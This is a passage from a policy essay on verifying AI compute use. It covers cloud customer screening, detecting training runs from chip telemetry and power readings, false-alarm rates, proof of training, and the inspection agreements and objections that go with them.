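The profile might include owners or directors with ties to a country of concern, network addresses there, unclear funding, and requests for far more computation than the best current models needed. Most of these are again proxies. Only the third and fourth steps concern use, and Egan and Heim concede that a provider would struggle to verify a customer's stated purpose. Some cloud services encrypt customers' work so that the provider cannot see it.

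Egan and Heim respond to the objection about cost by arguing that very few customers would qualify. They cite an estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million to train, so even a $100,000 investigation of a customer training such a model would add only 0.2% to the bill. The Chamber's objection is therefore much stronger against the Commerce proposal, which would have applied to every small foreign account. But a scheme for the largest customers would do nothing about criminals who rent a few servers, the problem the 2021 order was originally meant to address.

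### What bank checks catch

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide system for pausing large training runs, modeled partly on the rules against money laundering. Those rules have a mixed record. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide.

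Authorities recover very little criminal money. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system, and probably about 0.2%. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2016 that member states confiscated about 1.1% of criminal profits. These figures do not measure how much crime banks' checks on customers prevent. A drug dealer who has to pay a launderer or hide cash is worse off, and bank records help to convict people even when the money is gone. Nobody has a good estimate of that benefit, so the comparison with banks does not show that checks on cloud customers would work.

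The history suggests that enforcement matters. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports. Customers also began splitting their deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, and Congress later made that a crime.

A cloud customer could also divide its work among providers, though splitting up a training run causes more problems than splitting up a sum of cash. The providers would have to compare their records to notice, and American competition law may restrict this. Egan and Heim asked the government to publish guidance on what providers could share.

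Cloud companies would have an easier job than banks in one respect, because few customers buy enough computation to train a leading model. But they cannot see where a customer sends a finished model, whereas a bank can see where a payment goes.

### Telling training from other work

Workload classification means working out what type of job a chip is doing from external signs, without opening the customer's files. Training produces heavy traffic between chips and a regular rhythm in their power use. The chips calculate for a fraction of a second, exchange results, and start again, using less power during the exchange. Because they all wait for one another, the whole cluster's power use rises and falls about once a second, for weeks. A cluster answering users' questions has no such rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

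Three groups tested versions of this idea in 2026. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes the largest test on real hardware. It recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. The 1,404 runs covered nine kinds of chip, from a laptop chip to the B200. Some runs trained models of up to 70 billion parameters, while others ran finished models, mined cryptocurrency or rendered video. Software trained on part of the data then classified the rest as training or not, and was right for 98.2% of half-minute stretches.

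A cloud company that owns the machines could collect these readings from its customers' work today. But a government checking the company could not trust them, because the company controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari say the chips would need protected hardware that signs the readings and a way to stop anyone replacing the monitoring software.

An inspector could measure a chip's power use with their own instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. Their software separated training, running a model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. But somebody would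 have to fit and guard a probe on every chip. The test also used only one chip, training models of at most 21 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for a cluster of 50,000 chips.

A single meter on a data centre's main supply would be much easier to install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) adapts a method that physicists use to search for gravitational waves. The method can follow a faint rhythm as it speeds up and slows down, and needs only two power readings a second. The researchers had no measurements from a real data centre, so they tested the method on simulated power use, and they partly invented their model of a cluster serving users.

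| Test | Where the readings came from | Data | Result for undisguised work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026 | The chip's own sensors | 1,404 real runs on nine kinds of chip | 98.2% of half-minute stretches sorted correctly |
| Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026 | A probe on one chip's power cables | 930 real recordings | 97% sorted correctly into three types |
| Kimpson and colleagues, October 2026 | A meter for the whole building | Simulated | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms |

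Determined users could disguise training well enough for these methods to miss some of it, usually at a cost in speed or efficiency.

### False alarms when hidden training is rare

Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 customers who say they are not training models, and 10 of them are lying. It checks each customer once, using half a minute of readings. In Rahman and Tajdari's test, the software recognised 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. At those rates:

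- 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10 alarms would be right.
- 9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 306 alarms would be wrong.

Although the software is right 98% of the time, only about 3% of the 316 alarms would point to a customer who was really training. As with the 1,000 chip customers in the first section, this is because the activity being looked for is rare. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

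Checking more often produces more false alarms if every alarm counts. A day has 288 five-minute periods, so a 1% false-alarm rate in each would mean about three false alarms a day at an honestly run data centre, or more than 1,000 a year.

The company can do much better by combining the periods, since a real training run keeps raising alarms and chance errors do not. Kimpson and colleagues tried this on 2,000 simulated days without a hidden training run and got 3 false alarms, a rate of 0.15%. At that rate, the 10,000 customers would trigger about 15 false alarms. If the method still caught all 10 hidden runs, 40% of its alarms would be right.

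This remedy fails when the same honest customer sets off the alarm all day. The method detects the regular rhythm of training, but a finished model processing a huge batch of documents may have a similar rhythm, as may some scientific programs. If 1% of honest customers did work like this, they would add 100 false alarms, and the share of alarms that are correct would drop to about 8%.

These numbers are tolerable if an alarm leads to a phone call. A company could ask 125 customers what they were doing, and most could probably show it. But such alarms would be a poor basis for cutting customers off automatically or accusing a government of breaking a treaty.

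### A training run does not reveal its purpose

Even if an alarm correctly identified a customer training a large model, power readings, like billing records, would not show what the model was for.

A general model may have no single purpose to discover, because its developer trains it on a broad mixture of text and thousands of customers later decide what to do with it. The finished model can also run at another site. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive, so an inspector who watched the whole training run might never see the machines that used the result.

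Workload classification is most useful for rules about the size of training runs. The EU and California rely on developers to report or judge their own training compute. A regulator with power readings and billing records could look for large undeclared runs. Enforcing an agreement to ban training above a certain size would take little more than this, because the ban would apply whatever the model was for.

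Classification is much less useful for enforcing rules about military use or mass surveillance, which often involve running a finished model. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method that told different kinds of running models apart with 87% to 93% accuracy, but it made the chips at least thirteen times slower. Even an inspector who knew which model was running would not know whether its answers were going to a hospital or an army. The November 2026 rule's exemption for recommendation systems is also hard to check, because a modern recommender can look like a language model from outside.

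Getting closer to a user's purpose requires reading what goes into the model and what comes out. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, checking or restricting models in use, and found that fifteen could build on technology already in commercial products. They depend on the cooperation of the company that runs the model. None was adequate against a state that ran the model itself, the case that most worries the people who write export controls.

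### Inspectors and chips that report on themselves

Governments could agree to let each other check. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposed agreements. Seven rely on inspectors at data centres, six include inspections at short notice, four would use the chips themselves to verify the work they do, and two include customer checks by cloud companies.

In the strictest version, every AI chip would sit in a monitored building with cameras, power meters and network sensors. Inspectors would rerun samples of the declared work and switch off any machines they could not verify.

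In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari rated the main mechanisms by how close they are to working:

| Mechanism | What an inspector could learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres | Which machines are there, and what staff show the visitors | Usable now |
| Cloud billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Usable now |
| Electricity metering | Roughly how much computing a site does | Usable now |
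| Workload classification | Whether the work looks like training | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Secure counters inside chips | How many operations the chips have done | Needs research |
| Sealed areas inside chips that vouch for the work | Whether a run followed certain rules | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Whether a declared run happened as described | Needs research |
| Joint approval by several states, enforced by the chips | Which runs the states had authorised | Speculative |

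Most of the mechanisms that already work are the ones that reveal least about the computation. Visits, like the post-shipment checks of the 1990s, can show where a machine is but not what it is used for. They also need many people and cannot be continuous.

Proof of training would go further. A developer would save copies of its model at intervals during training and list the data used between them. It would immediately give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that it could not secretly alter them later. The inspectors would then pick a stretch of the run, repeat it on computers that both sides trusted, and check that it turned one saved copy into the next. This could expose a false account of a declared run, but not an undeclared run on hidden chips, because the inspectors would have nothing to repeat.

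A record of the training data would also give some evidence of a model's purpose, for example by showing that a developer had trained it on virus genomes or pictures of tanks. The evidence would be weak for a general model, whose data might be nearly the same whether its users planned to teach physics or design weapons. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task because uranium enriched to 90% has few civilian uses, so measuring enrichment gives them better evidence of intent than any reading from an AI chip could.

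Chips that report their own work would take years to develop and deploy. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and the owner may be able to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that better mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to spread widely enough as customers replaced old chips. If work began in 2027, an agreement could not depend on them until sometime between 2032 and 2035.

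Ansari suggests accepting less than perfect security, as nuclear inspectors do. Their seals must show when someone has broken them but need not be unbreakable. That may be enough between states that would face consequences if caught. Detection would matter less to a government ready to leave the agreement.

Inspectors also have to know where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* cites work by Epoch AI, which searched only for large sites and found those holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong partly to smaller known companies and partly to unknown owners, who hold hundreds of thousands of chips and perhaps millions. An inspectorate with legal powers would do better because it could demand records.

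Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run roughly 10,000 H100s. A cluster of that size running at 40% of its peak speed would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. A site just too small for satellites to find reliably could therefore train a model that the EU would presume to pose a systemic risk. Better training methods will make smaller sites more useful, and *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that the search for hidden chips will be the first part of an agreement to fail.

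### Who objects to being watched

Cloud customers would object that monitoring endangers their secrets. The main reply is that power and temperature readings contain no files, code or data. That is true, but Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments that recovered the design and weights of models from physical emissions, and others that reconstructed users' text. A foreign inspector could use a fast probe to steal the model it was meant to monitor.

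Slower instruments would probably reveal less. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one in every 256 readings. The building meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose would take a few readings a second for thousands of chips at once. An agreement could specify the slowest adequate meter, although slower meters also detect less.

Monitoring would affect more people if customers split their work. Members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology noted that if someone could split a sensitive job across ten clusters, the threshold for monitoring might have to be ten times lower. Providers might also have to compare payments, identities and timing across accounts. Most of those affected would be researchers, start-ups and ordinary companies. Other members replied that a threshold aimed at the largest models could still cover few customers,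 since typical work uses far less computation.

The reply holds for most university laboratories at present. But a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $9 million, so a threshold ten times lower would affect customers spending about $900,000 on one run, which many companies can afford. Reading the requests that people send to a finished model would be much more intrusive, because it could expose what individual users ask about.

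States would object too, as China did to American inspections of exported computers. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that tighter checks make a country more afraid of espionage and more motivated to rely on its own chips. Once it relies on them, the United States loses the influence that made the checks possible.

A chip that another country could switch off would be even harder to accept. Ansari calls this objection political, not technical, because many states would refuse to give one government that power. A shutdown could require approval from several governments, but nobody has worked out the details. Designers could also publish the plans for the monitoring hardware so that each country's engineers could check it for hidden functions.

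Reciprocal inspections would answer part of the complaint. Export licences open only the buyer's country to inspection, whereas an agreement could require every party to accept it. From 1988 to 2001, American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's missile sites to check that both sides had given up a class of missiles. A similar AI agreement would bring Chinese inspectors to the buildings where American companies keep the weights of their best models. The companies would have good reason to keep the inspectors outside, where they might learn from the electricity meter that a large model was being trained, but not what it was for.
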